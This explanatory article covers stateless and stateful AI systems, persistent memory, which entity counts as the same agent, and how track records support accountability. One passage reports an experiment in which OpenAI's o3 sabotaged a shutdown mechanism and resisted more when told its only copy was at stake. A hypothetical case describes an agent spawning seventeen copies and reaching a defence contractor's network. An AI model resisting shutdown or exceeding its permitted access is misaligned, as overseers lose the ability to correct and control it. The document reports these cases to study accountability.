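# Stateless and stateful AI systems: how persistent memory changes accountability, track records and responsibility

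## What stateless and stateful systems are, and what accountability asks of them

A stateless AI system carries nothing over from one interaction to the next, so its output depends only on its fixed configuration and the current input. An example is a translation service that turns a paragraph into French and then discards it. A stateful system keeps information from earlier interactions, and that information affects what it does later. For example, an assistant might suggest meatless recipes in June because its user mentioned being vegetarian in March.

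"Stateless" and "stateful" are terms from computer engineering, where they describe web servers and network protocols as well as AI. The distinction matters to more people now that companies sell AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for people. When an agent does harm, the people affected will want to know what happened and who must answer for it. How that inquiry goes depends on what the agent stored and what other people recorded about it.

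### Why a language model retains nothing between calls

Most current assistants and agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The developer freezes the weights when training ends, and each fixed set of weights is one model version. To answer a question, the model uses the incoming text and its weights to compute how probable each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. This process doesn't change the weights, so the model version is the same after the answer as it was before the question. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call language models stateless because each query and response stands alone unless someone supplies more context.

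A chat appears continuous because the software around the model resends the conversation with every new message. The tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery demonstrates this with a few lines of code. A user introduces herself as Alice and says she is learning about API infrastructure. In a second call, she asks for her name and subject, but the program sends only that question, and the model replies that it has no information about her. When the program sends the question again with the first exchange in front of it, the model answers correctly, although the model itself has not changed. Because every turn includes all the earlier ones, the amount of text to process keeps growing.

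In the tutorial's other version, a user called Bob sends only his new message and a session identifier. The server uses the identifier to fetch the history from a database, adds the message, passes the whole text to the model and saves the reply. The model still receives the full history on every call, but the operator of the service now holds the record of the conversation, whereas software on Alice's side holds hers. This difference matters considerably for accountability.

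A stateless model can give different answers to the same question because, as Perrier and Bennett point out, models draw their output at random from the probabilities they compute. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has memory. They also argue that re-sending context leaves the underlying model stateless, because any apparent persistence then depends on how somebody curates the earlier text. This is true of the model, but a finished product usually has many other parts, and these can hold state in several places.

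### Where state can live

The shortest-lived place to keep information is the context window, the text a language model can take into account at one time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with durable state, describes the window as volatile working memory that vanishes when the call to the model ends. A very large window can hold a year of chats, but someone still has to decide to put them there. Session history, the stored conversation that the software re-sends to the model, lasts longer, either until the conversation closes or for as long as the operator keeps it.

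Notes and databases that the agent itself writes can outlast any single conversation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe how such a store works in three operations. As the agent works it produces material φ, such as tool outputs, partial plans and feedback. A formation step F selects what may be useful later, and an evolution step E merges the selection into the store M, resolving conflicts and dropping what has little value. When the agent next has to act, a retrieval step R draws from the store a signal m that suits the situation:

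M(new) = E(F(M, φ)), m = R(M, o, Q), a = π(o, m, Q)

Here o is what the agent observes now, Q is the task, and π is the agent's policy, the rule that turns these inputs into an action a. If m never contains anything from earlier interactions, the agent is stateless, however capable it is. Hu and colleagues add that one store can serve as both short-term and long-term memory, and that the two differ in when the system writes to the store and reads from it.

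Task lists and permissions let past interactions affect what a system does now, though few people would call them memory. Ding and colleagues therefore prefer the wider term "persistent state", which covers open commitments, credentials, consents and the conditions that trigger an action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 include everyday examples, such as scheduled tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives and a browser session that may stay signed in to a website for later tasks. A user who switched off everything labelled "memory" could still have an agent that acts on an instruction from last month using a saved login.

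Memory lasts longest in the model's weights. A developer can train on past conversations to produce a new model version, which all its users then share. Hu and colleagues call this parametric memory, as distinct from memory kept as text and from latent memory, which consists of the model's internal numerical representations. Unlike a text note, which has an author, a date and a delete button, information absorbed into weights has no separate entry that anyone could open or remove.

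### Always-on agents and the six questions

Ding and colleagues use the term always-on agent for an agent whose behaviour depends on earlier state beyond the current prompt or task. An agent that runs once a day and reads its notes qualifies, but one that runs continuously and clears everything between requests does not. The definition requires that the same agent be recoverable after a session ends or the system restarts, that it own durable state it can change, and that it be able to use that state in later action. State that the agent writes but never reads does not count.

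Their first condition makes the definition of an always-on agent narrower than plain statefulness. It also presupposes an answer to what counts as the same agent, and the candidates range from the model to the owner. Where the stored state has real consequences, Ding and colleagues add a duty called temporal accountability, though an agent that fails in it still counts as always-on. The system should record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, and someone should be able to find and repair contaminated state.

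They propose six questions to ask about any single stored item, which they call authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. For example, an agent's store might contain the line "Reorder printer ink for Maria without asking."

- **Authority:** who allowed this line to influence the agent's actions, and does the permission still stand? Maria may have withdrawn it in the spring.
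- **Scope:** which user, task, tool or period does it cover? Her home printer is one thing and her employer's account another.
- **Mutability:** can anyone revise the line, replace it or lock it, and does it ever expire?
- **Provenance:** where did it come from, when, and through what changes? Maria may have typed it, or the agent may have condensed it from a shop's marketing email.
- **Recoverability:** if the line proves wrong, can someone trace the orders that followed from it and reverse them?
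- **Actionability:** is it a piece of evidence, a preference, a policy, a reusable skill or a commitment that the agent will execute?

The answers depend on one another, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Without provenance, nobody can establish who authorised the ink orders or work out which ones to cancel. Ding and colleagues single out actionability because items that lead more directly to action need stronger guarantees on authority, provenance and recoverability. A wrong commitment spends money, which is more serious than the spoiled answer a wrong fact may produce. The questions also cover a failure that tests of recall miss, in which an agent retrieves Maria's line word for word but acts wrongly because she has revoked it.

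Ding and colleagues' demands apply to state that a system retains and acts on in ways that have consequences, which would include the ink. A sceptic could object that most stored state is disposable and that a stale preference only needs overwriting. Ding and colleagues accept this for ephemeral state.

### Three hard cases

An agent with no conversation history can still be stateful. If it opens a file each morning that it wrote the day before, yesterday's work affects today's, even though its model is stateless and every run begins blank. Ding and colleagues also classify coding agents that store a project's conventions as stateful. Without the file, the same software would be stateless. If a human editor maintained the file and the agent could only read it, the system would fall outside Ding and colleagues' definition, because it would be consulting reference material that it neither owns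 nor alters. Its answers might still change from one day to the next, but the editor would have caused the change.

When a user pastes old chats into a model that stores nothing, the reply depends on earlier interactions. Ding and colleagues still do not count the system as stateful, because it receives the context for one occasion and does not choose what to keep. The user makes that choice and can leave things out or rewrite them. Perrier and Bennett warn that an incomplete or altered history can erase or reverse earlier decisions. But an ordinary chat application does much the same pasting automatically, and the text that reaches the model may be identical whether the user or the application stored and selected it. The same call can therefore be stateless for the company that runs the model and stateful for the person using the application.

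The third case is a fleet of agents that share one workspace. None of them needs a private memory. One agent can write down a fix for a software fault, and another, started an hour later, can read the note and act on it. Ding and colleagues count such a fleet as always-on and attach extra obligations to it. Someone must settle who owns each item, whether the permission behind it is still current, and how to compensate for side effects. An agent cut off from the workspace starts from nothing, because the state belongs to the group. Sharing that state also means that one agent can rely on another's mistake.

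In all three cases, inspecting the model alone doesn't show whether the system is stateful, because statefulness is a property of the model together with the software, stores and permissions around it. Its degree depends on how much the system keeps, for how long, and how far the stored material can authorize actions. Developers can increase or reduce it without changing the model's weights. In 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that carries out tasks on a virtual computer, with memory switched off. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists that choice among the product's safety measures.

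### What ChatGPT and its personal agents keep in late 2026

OpenAI has since moved a long way in the other direction. Its June 2026 product announcement, *Dreaming*, describes the change. Saved memories, introduced in April 2024, were short notes written during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that synthesises memories from past chats without any request. The version released in June 2026 builds on that process and revises its entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026.

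According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of autumn 2026, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected applications such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and a list of sources may appear beneath a personalised answer. OpenAI states that the summary can omit details and that the sources may not show every factor behind a response, so in terms of the six questions, users get partial provenance.

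Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the instruction "Don't mention this again" reduces later references but leaves the original source in place. To remove a fact altogether, the user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the chats, the files and the connected applications. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. On personal accounts, it may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the relevant setting is on, so this information could affect the models' weights.

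The same page describes several settings between stateless and fully stateful, so whether ChatGPT remembers depends on the chat and its settings. A temporary chat creates no memories, though the user can let it read existing ones. A locked chat can use regular memory, but messages sent while the lock is on do not personalise other chats. With project-only memory, conversations inside a project can refer to one another but to nothing outside it.

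Personal agents keep more state. In *Introducing dots*, the launch announcement of 29 September 2026, OpenAI calls its new dots "always-on agents", and they fit both the survey's definition and the everyday meaning of the phrase. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory, learns how its user likes to work and continues with a project between conversations. Each dot has its own computer, and users set its goals and define what it may do alone, partly through custom rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). These goals and rules are persistent state with high actionability. Since 2 December, dots have been available worldwide on the Plus subscription and are on by default for enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

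*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) is a user's account of the first days with a dot, which he named Puck. Puck could at first access only its own virtual computer, and it asked for more permissions as tasks required them. OpenAI allowed him only one dot, so all his exchanges with it were in one growing thread that he could not search. He could open a list of Puck's recent activity. This list is a different kind of record from Puck's memory of him, but the two are easy to confuse when they appear in the same application.

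### Memory and logs

Persistent memory is stored information that the system reads back in later interactions. A log is a record of the system's actions that people or other systems can inspect, even if the system itself cannot read it. A system can have either one without the other.

| | Someone else keeps a log | Nobody else keeps a log |
|---|---|---|
| **The system remembers** | A personal agent that learns its user's habits and also has an activity list | A feature that turns computer use into memories and discards the underlying record |
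| **The system does not remember** | A shop's chatbot that starts every conversation blank while the shop files the transcripts | A model running on a private laptop that saves nothing when the window closes |

Voorhees's dot belongs in the top left. ChatGPT's Computer History feature, which forms memories from events in a user's applications and websites, comes close to the top right. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI says it does not keep the event files after processing unless the law requires it, so a memory can keep influencing answers after the files behind it are gone. A deleted saved memory moves the opposite way, because ChatGPT no longer uses it but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days.

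One file can be both memory and log, as a chat history is when the assistant draws on it and the user scrolls through it. But a good memory is often a poor log, because updating it can erase what it said before. The Singapore note is more useful to the traveller after the system has rewritten it, but an investigator who wants to know what the assistant had stored on 1 July needs the old wording and the date of the change. Some plans include a version history for saved memories, which would help. The shop's chatbot remembers nothing, yet it may be far easier to investigate because its transcripts don't change. So remembering more does not by itself make a system more accountable.

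### Accountability and the kinds of responsibility

Accountability requires more than a perfect log. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition is general. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist.

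The exchange between the actor and the forum usually has three stages. The actor reports what it did and, where something went wrong, gives its reasons. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum judges the actor's conduct. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because they distinguish being held to account from volunteering information, although the forum need not impose any. The consequences can also be informal or come from outside the forum. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still secure redress, and an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to apply the pressure.

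On this definition, accountability requires transparency, but transparency alone is not enough. A company that publishes its agent's activity records has informed the public, but no particular forum has examined the records and the company has not had to justify anything. The records provide material for the first stage of accountability, but some party must also be obliged to explain them. That party can be the deployer, the person or organisation that put the system to use, whether or not the system remembers what it did.

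The word "responsibility" covers several things that an inquiry has to keep separate. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists among the tasks of accountability establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and being able to impose sanctions. In an example from OpenAI's account of stale memory, a user back from Singapore asks for take-out that is still open tonight, and the assistant, working from an outdated note, recommends restaurants in Singapore. If an agent with access to a payment card had ordered the meal, each of these tasks would raise a separate question.

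Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the outcome. Here that includes the outdated note, the model that relied on it, the process that should have updated it, and perhaps the user, who never mentioned flying home. Answerability is the duty and ability to explain and justify conduct to someone entitled to ask. The note cannot do this, but the company that runs the service can if it kept enough records to reconstruct what the agent retrieved. Blame is the judgement that someone fell short of a standard they could have met. A company that tested its updating process thoroughly might be able to explain the error in full but deserve little blame. Liability is the legal duty to bear the consequences, usually by paying. It can fall on a party that nobody blames, as when a seller must refund a faulty product it could not have checked.

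Memory affects these four differently. It adds to the list of causes, since a sentence stored months ago can help bring about a purchase. It may help or hinder answerability, depending on whether anyone can recover what the memory contained at the time. It does not decide blame or liability, which depend on standards and rules that people set. Accountability in Bovens's sense is also retrospective: the forum questions the actor after the event, so the actor must still exist and be identifiable. A company usually meets this condition, but an AI agent may by then be running on a different model version, with a rewritten memory, under the same name.

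## Which entity persists: model, instance, persona, memory or owner

An AI agent has parts that correspond to a human employee's body, memory and legal name, but these parts can separate. In a human they stay together, so investigators looking into a past act rarely have to decide which of them is the employee.

Suppose a dental clinic runs an agent called Wren to answer its email, and in March Wren sends one patient's records to another. The first patient complains in September. By then the clinic may have cleared Wren's memory, moved it to a newer model or started a second copy for another branch. Whether the clinic still has the agent that sent the records depends on what counts as the agent.

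Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, divide this kind of problem in two. One part asks what belongs to a single individual at a given moment, and the other asks whether that individual lasts. They are interested in minds, but the same two questions arise for Wren whether or not it has one. Four cases test the possible answers:

1. The clinic wipes Wren's memory and changes nothing else.
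2. The clinic keeps the memory and replaces the model.
3. The clinic copies the memory into two processes, and both keep running.
4. Seventeen copies work on one task.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2030, in which a householder lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which call on a GPT-7 service and a cluster of small Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" that authorised one of the routes. The case raises the question of whether the original Claude agent and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

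### Model versions

A model version counts as one entity because it is one fixed set of weights, and it lasts as long as anyone keeps the file. Kulveit, in *The Pando Problem*, says that counting by weights is probably the most common approach in AI safety research, where people ask, for example, whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.

If the entity that persists is the model version, all four cases have clear answers. Wiping Wren's memory leaves the version unchanged, replacing the model brings in a different version, and all copies run the same version, whether there are two or seventeen. But the version behind Wren also serves many other customers, whose agents had nothing to do with the clinic's email.

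In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a manuscript of November 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that people talk to the model. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons: a model is an abstract function that exists whether or not anybody runs it, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much with context that no coherent description fits all of it. The last reason matters most here. If Wren's mistake came from a bad entry in its notes, the same version with other notes might never make it. But if the mistake came from the weights, the version is what all the affected customers have in common.

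### Instances and threads

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. Successive messages in one conversation can go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can process several conversations at once, so it is hard to identify an instance with particular hardware. Philosophers therefore also speak of a virtual instance, the model as it runs on a single conversation, whichever machines do the computing.

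Chalmers prefers a slightly larger unit, the thread, which is a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. A thread survives when a service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model during a chat. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch ends one individual and begins another.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that successive steps of computation share only a transcript and similar weights, which is too little for anything to persist, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. As a model processes text, it stores numerical vectors for each fragment and draws on the relevant ones for each later fragment. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading systems, a prediction made after 100 fragments uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to those fragments,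 each carrying 128 numbers. A replacement model has to process the transcript again from the start with its own weights.

None of this helps the patient much, because the conversation in which Wren sent the records ended in March, and the virtual instance ended with it. Even a thread lasts only while something continues the conversation. An investigator needs to identify the instance to find which run sent the email and what was in its context, but by September there is no instance left to correct. Copying the memory into two processes produces two instances, and the swarm contains seventeen, plus the one that started them.

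### Personas

Wren's regular correspondents may recognise it by its manner. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) examines how people judge a reply to be "so Claude" without knowing which model, process or conversation produced it. Loi proposes showing judges unfamiliar replies with the brand name and stock phrases removed. If the judges still recognised the style, the best explanation might be a real character, meaning an organised set of dispositions that supports predictions about new replies. Loi reports no results from such a test.

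Even with a positive result, the clinic would not know what sent the email. A person or another model can imitate Claude's style, and Claude can follow an instruction to write differently. Kulveit similarly argues that one model can support many characters, and that a developer with enough training data could probably recreate a character on a different model.

Beckmann and Butlin consider personas serious candidates for the entity that persists, because researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. A persona-based individual might be the stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps the same persona, or all the stretches with that persona across the model's conversations. Both versions require personas to be discrete and stable inside the model, and Loi notes that the evidence for this is still preliminary.

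Keeling and Street (2026) ask whether these characters have minds that continue over time, or exist only as projections by the user. A more basic difficulty for accountability is that two systems can share a character and still be two systems. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) separates a system's functional identity from the number of systems that realise it, so two systems can have the same functional self and remain two candidates for moral concern. Similarly, two receptionists may have the same training and temperament, but only one of them sent the letter. Wren's persona would probably survive a memory wipe, and might survive a new model if that model could reproduce it. Both copies would have it, as would all seventeen members of a swarm unless someone gave them different roles.

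### Memory and the software around it

Ding and colleagues' definition of an always-on agent required that the same agent be recoverable after a restart, without settling what made it the same. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, offer an answer. They define the lasting part of an agent at time t as

P(t) = (I(t), M(t), B(t))

I is the identity record, which includes the agent's name, relationships and values. M is its private memory, including unfinished work, and B is its "body", the versioned code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the software that runs it and the host machine form a separate set that can be replaced, as can chat accounts and other channels. On this view, the clinic could move Wren to another company's model and another email provider without creating a new agent.

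The parts of P can change. In a simple migration, the identity and body keep their versions, while the memory may grow but must continue from its recorded past. The old deployment first stops accepting work, and the software raises an authority number so that it can reject anything still carrying the old number. The software then saves a checkpoint, validates it, connects the new model and accounts, loads the saved state, and runs its checks before resuming.

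The authority number deals with copying. If the clinic copies Wren's directory to a second server, both processes have the same name and memories, and nobody could tell them apart by asking about the past. Under Zhao and Zhao's rule, "copying memory does not copy authority", so only the authorised successor continues as Wren, and the other process is a replica or a descendant. A full wipe is harder to classify. Their rules forbid a silent reset but allow a separately authorised repair of memory, so the classification depends partly on whether someone approved and recorded the change.

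The researchers tested the design on a working agent, which they moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory, code revision and 22 past task identifiers survived all three changes. In a separate supervised study, five round trips between Codex and another runtime, Muse, succeeded at the first attempt, as did five matched runs that did not switch. When the researchers killed a worker process partway through another task, the system recovered from the checkpoint and rejected a late reply to the abandoned request.

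These simple tasks show that stored state can survive a move but, as Zhao and Zhao acknowledge, not that the agent behaves the same afterwards. Wren might keep every memory yet become much more careless with patients' records under its new model. Zhao and Zhao's guarantees also do not cover a malicious copy with its own working credentials, which an investigator would most want to find.

Like Zhao and Zhao's proposal, Chalmers's thread lets the individual survive a change of model. But Chalmers ties the thread to a conversation, whereas Zhao and Zhao treat a conversation as one more replaceable connection. Starting a new chat would end the thread but leave their agent intact. Chalmers wants to know what users are talking to, while Zhao and Zhao want a rule for running software and make no claim about personhood.

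Kulveit lists the conversation, the model, the model family, the character and even a loose collective of similarly trained AIs as possible individuals, and doesn't pick one. Kulveit thinks AI systems are about as strange as Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah with one root system. Each trunk can count as a separate tree because a forester can fell it without the others falling, but by another standard the whole grove is one organism.

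Douglas and colleagues (2026), whose work Loi summarises, distinguish six ways an AI system could draw the boundary of its self: its weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or the model together with its surrounding software. Zhao and Zhao's agent is closest to a lineage, since it keeps its recorded history while the model running it can change. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* reports that Douglas and colleagues also found that the framing a model adopts can influence its behaviour and self-reports. Loi observes that a boundary is not correct just because a model accepts it.

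An experiment by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues discuss, offers similar evidence. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers replaced "yourself" with "the machine" in the instruction to allow a shutdown. Models that had already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. Models are sensitive to wording in general, so this evidence is suggestive at most, but how an operator describes an agent's identity to it may affect its behavior.

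### Product names and legal owners

A product name identifies one thing because a company decides what to sell under it, and it lasts as long as the company keeps using it. Wren keeps its name through all four changes, so patients can complain about "Wren" without knowing anything about model versions. But this also makes the name a poor guide to behaviour, as when ChatGPT kept its name while OpenAI rebuilt its memory. Other people can easily use a name too, so a log entry that gives an agent's name as Claude does not establish who ran it.

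The legal owner is usually the easiest candidate to find again. Arbel and colleagues point out that a corporation persists even if every part of it changes. It can own property, be sued in its own name and bear responsibility for an employee's wrongdoing even when nobody knows which employee was at fault. They use the term "thin identity" for the link between an AI's action and the human or organisation behind it. If the clinic is a company, it is the same company in September as in March, whatever it has done to Wren in between.

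But someone has to establish the link first, and people who risk liability have a motive to hide it. Starting another instance is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company. An owner may also be bankrupt, dead or beyond the court's reach. Several organisations may be involved in producing one email, including the clinic, the model's developer and the supplier of the memory software, and a court has to choose among them. If the clinic sold its business, the software could keep running unchanged under a new owner.

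| Candidate | Memory wiped | Memory kept, model replaced | Memory copied into two processes | Seventeen copies on one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | Same | Different | One | One |
| **Virtual instance** | Different, as in any new conversation | Different | Two | Seventeen |
| **Thread** | Ends if the conversation is lost | Same | Two branches | Seventeen, if each has its own context |
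| **Persona** | Probably the same | Same only if the new model reproduces it | One, in two places | One, unless roles differ |
| **Memory and software** | Broken, unless authorised as a repair | Same | One history, one authorised successor | One history; the count needs a stated policy |
| **Named product** | Same | Same | One | One |
| **Legal owner** | Same | Same | One, if it runs both | One, if it runs them all |

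The name and the owner stay the same in every case because neither depends on how the agent works. For the same reason, they do little to help the clinic predict what Wren will do next. The units that help more are also the ones that a software update can disrupt. Someone who followed John Locke in tying blame to memory would think the wipe mattered most, although the patient's records went astray either way.

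### Six difficulties in counting agents

Real cases are harder to classify than the table suggests. Arbel and colleagues count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires that work together to produce action. They require only behaviour that looks like the pursuit of stable goals, not consciousness. Even so, they find six difficulties.

Swarms are the most obvious case in which entities are hard to count. The seventeen Claudes have separate tasks and contexts but serve one request, and it is hard to say where one bundle of goals stops and the next begins. Counting by model could also divide a group that acts together, such as the Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and Alexa systems in the story, which come from different companies.

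A developer can update an agent's weights one month and its instructions the next, while its context changes every day. This gradual replacement raises the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, which asks whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one at a time. Psychological continuity between one stage and the next doesn't settle how much the agent can change in total and still be the same agent.

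It is difficult to find a general rule for which entity persists, because instances are created and destroyed rapidly, and one may last for a single scan of a router while another lasts for years. Anyone copying a system must also decide whether to duplicate only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation as well. Afterwards, two systems may each have a claim to be the original, with each retaining a different share of its psychology.

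The last difficulty is that researchers cannot yet read an agent's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

Good records would reduce some of these problems. If the householder's system had logged which process started each instance, on whose instructions and when it stopped, an investigator could reconstruct the swarm after it had vanished. Logs could not settle how much of Wren can change, because that depends on a decision about what counts as the same agent. Compensation may not require that decision, since a clinic that ran every copy can pay for the harm any of them caused. The decision becomes pressing when someone wants to sanction the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues argue that this requires thick identity, which means distinguishing one agent from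 others as a lasting unit with coherent goals.

### Measuring identity over time

Researchers can measure how stable an agent is without first deciding what the agent is. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, treat identity as the set of attributes that stay within a chosen distance of their earlier values over a chosen period. They propose five scores, most of which run from 0 to 1:

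- **Identifiability:** start the agent many times from the same description, ask who it is, and find the largest share of answers that match one expected description.
- **Continuity:** the share of questions about earlier steps in a session that it answers correctly. Told at step one that its ID is 2934, can it give the number at step four?
- **Consistency:** the average share of answer pairs that agree when the questions are paraphrases of one another.
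- **Persistence:** how closely its accounts of its identity and goals match from one session to the next.
- **Recovery:** how far corrections bring it back after something has disturbed it.

With d as the distance between two states, recovery after k corrections is

R(k) = max(0, 1 − d(recovered state, original state) / d(disturbed state, original state))

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. An agent that returns all the way scores 1, and one that stays where the disturbance left it scores 0.

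Perrier and Bennett ran five experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. Every published score was 0 or 1. The agent scored 0 for identifiability in all five experiments. It scored 1 for continuity in three, consistency in four, persistence in three and recovery in one. Perrier and Bennett suggest that a looser matching rule might change the identifiability result. In the table, recovery also scored 0 in the experiment designed to test it, although they write in the discussion that strong corrective prompts worked. The scores are therefore better read as a demonstration of the method than as a finding about today's agents.

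The agents also did planning tasks. In one experiment, the agent had a perfect identity persistence score both with and without memory retrieval, but with retrieval it chose tools less appropriately and described its plans less consistently.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tested newer models with a benchmark called PAI-Bench. Each agent received a written identity with a name, a mission, values, a form of address for its collaborator and a "direct parent", the named identity from which it descends. Zhao and Zhao gave sixteen invented identities to each of three versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol, and ran 32 tests on each combination, for a total of 1,536 responses. Each test started a new conversation but kept the stored identity. The agents could not access the expected answers.

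When asked directly, the agents named their parent in 48 of 48 cases. When asked to describe in four sentences who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator, they named it in only 1 of 48. Their own name appeared in 14 of these self-portraits, and the label of the underlying software in 39. In a follow-up with eight identities, explicitly asking for each item raised the number of self-portraits that included name, parent and form of address from 0 to 7. The agents therefore had access to these facts but often left them out unless asked for them.

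GPT-6 Astra graded the responses. The table gives its scores for Luna, Terra and Sol in that order, as percentages. Eight identities were wholly synthetic, and the other eight blended features of dead public figures.

| What the tests covered | Synthetic identities | Blended identities |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling and combining identity facts | 75.9 / 71.4 / 77.7 | 79.9 / 77.7 / 79.0 |
| Acting on stated values and habits | 56.2 / 56.8 / 79.7 | 65.6 / 55.7 / 83.3 |
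| Resisting false claims about identity | 57.0 / 55.5 / 65.6 | 53.1 / 60.2 / 70.3 |
| Keeping the identity through distractions | 83.8 / 70.3 / 92.8 | 74.1 / 71.6 / 86.2 |
| Accepting authorised changes and refusing others | 85.2 / 61.7 / 89.1 | 67.2 / 51.6 / 73.4 |
| Keeping its line of descent straight | 87.5 / 78.1 / 78.1 | 83.6 / 82.8 / 75.8 |

The graders disagreed enough to make small differences unreliable. When Claude Opus 5 graded the responses for the synthetic identities, its average was 12.5 percentage points lower than Astra's, and the two gave the same grade only 48.3% of the time. Each figure is also based on one response per test. The counts of names and parents are more reliable because they do not depend on a grader. The benchmark compared fresh installations on different models and did not follow an agent through a change of model, so it does not show whether Wren would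 act the same after the clinic replaced its model.

An agent that can recite a rule also may not have it in context when it acts. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, formalise this difference with two persistence scores. Wren's identity might consist of its name, its role and a rule against disclosing patients' records. Weak persistence is the share of time windows in which each item is active at some step. Strong persistence is the share in which all of them are active at the same step, so it can never exceed the weak score. If Wren's name is in the context at step one, its role at step two and the privacy rule at step three, the window counts only towards the weak score. Wren could state the rule correctly when a manager asked about it, and still send the records when the software had not retrieved the rule.

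### Prediction, compensation and correction

The right unit depends on what the clinic, the patient or a regulator needs it for. Beckmann and Butlin take a similar position about minds and accept that there may be no single correct solution.

The best unit for predicting behaviour is the configuration, meaning the model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions and memory. Even a minor part can matter a lot. In PAI-Bench, Zhao and Zhao kept the identity and model the same and changed only the software labels shown at startup, and the number of self-portraits containing the agent's full name rose from 1 of 8 to 7 of 8. If every change counted, Wren would have a new configuration whenever it saved a note, and any record of its conduct would stop applying within a day. Anyone relying on the record has to judge which changes are large enough to weaken it.

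Compensation requires a legal person who can receive the patient's claim and pay it, which neither a set of weights nor a memory file can do. The claim does not depend on whether Wren kept its memory or whether the model used in September is the same as the one used in March, as long as the patient can connect the email to the clinic or another responsible party.

A correction has to reach the part that caused the error and every copy of that part. If the cause was a false entry in Wren's memory, the repair has to cover that memory and the software around it, including the copy at the other branch. A recorded line of descent, like the one Zhao and Zhao propose, would help the clinic find the copies. If the cause was in the weights, the clinic can work around it, but only a change to the model would remove it for the developer's other customers.

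Using several units lets an operator choose whichever is convenient. The clinic could advertise Wren's three years of reliable service, which treats the product name as the unit, and then answer the patient's complaint by saying that a model it has since retired sent the email. To prevent this, the clinic would have to state in advance which changes begin a new record, and apply the same rule to Wren's successes and mistakes.

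## When past behaviour predicts future behaviour

People can use Wren's record in two ways, whichever unit the clinic chooses for it. They can use it to reward or punish whoever is responsible for the agent, which turns the record into a reputation, or they can treat it purely as evidence of what the agent will do next. It is useful as evidence only to the extent that the system that produced it matches the system that will act next.

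The past behaviour of a stateless system with a fixed configuration is unusually good evidence of its future behaviour. If Wren carried nothing over between emails, its thousandth reply would come from the same configuration as its first, so the earlier replies would be a fair sample of how that configuration handles a dental clinic's email. A human employee's past work is weaker evidence, because people learn and get tired.

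### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails on any given run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make a clean record just 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a system with a rate above 0.1% would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time.

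Testers also use the rule in reverse to decide how many runs to do. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents work through different network interfaces, testers need a few hundred runs in each condition to assert that the chance of damage is below 1%.

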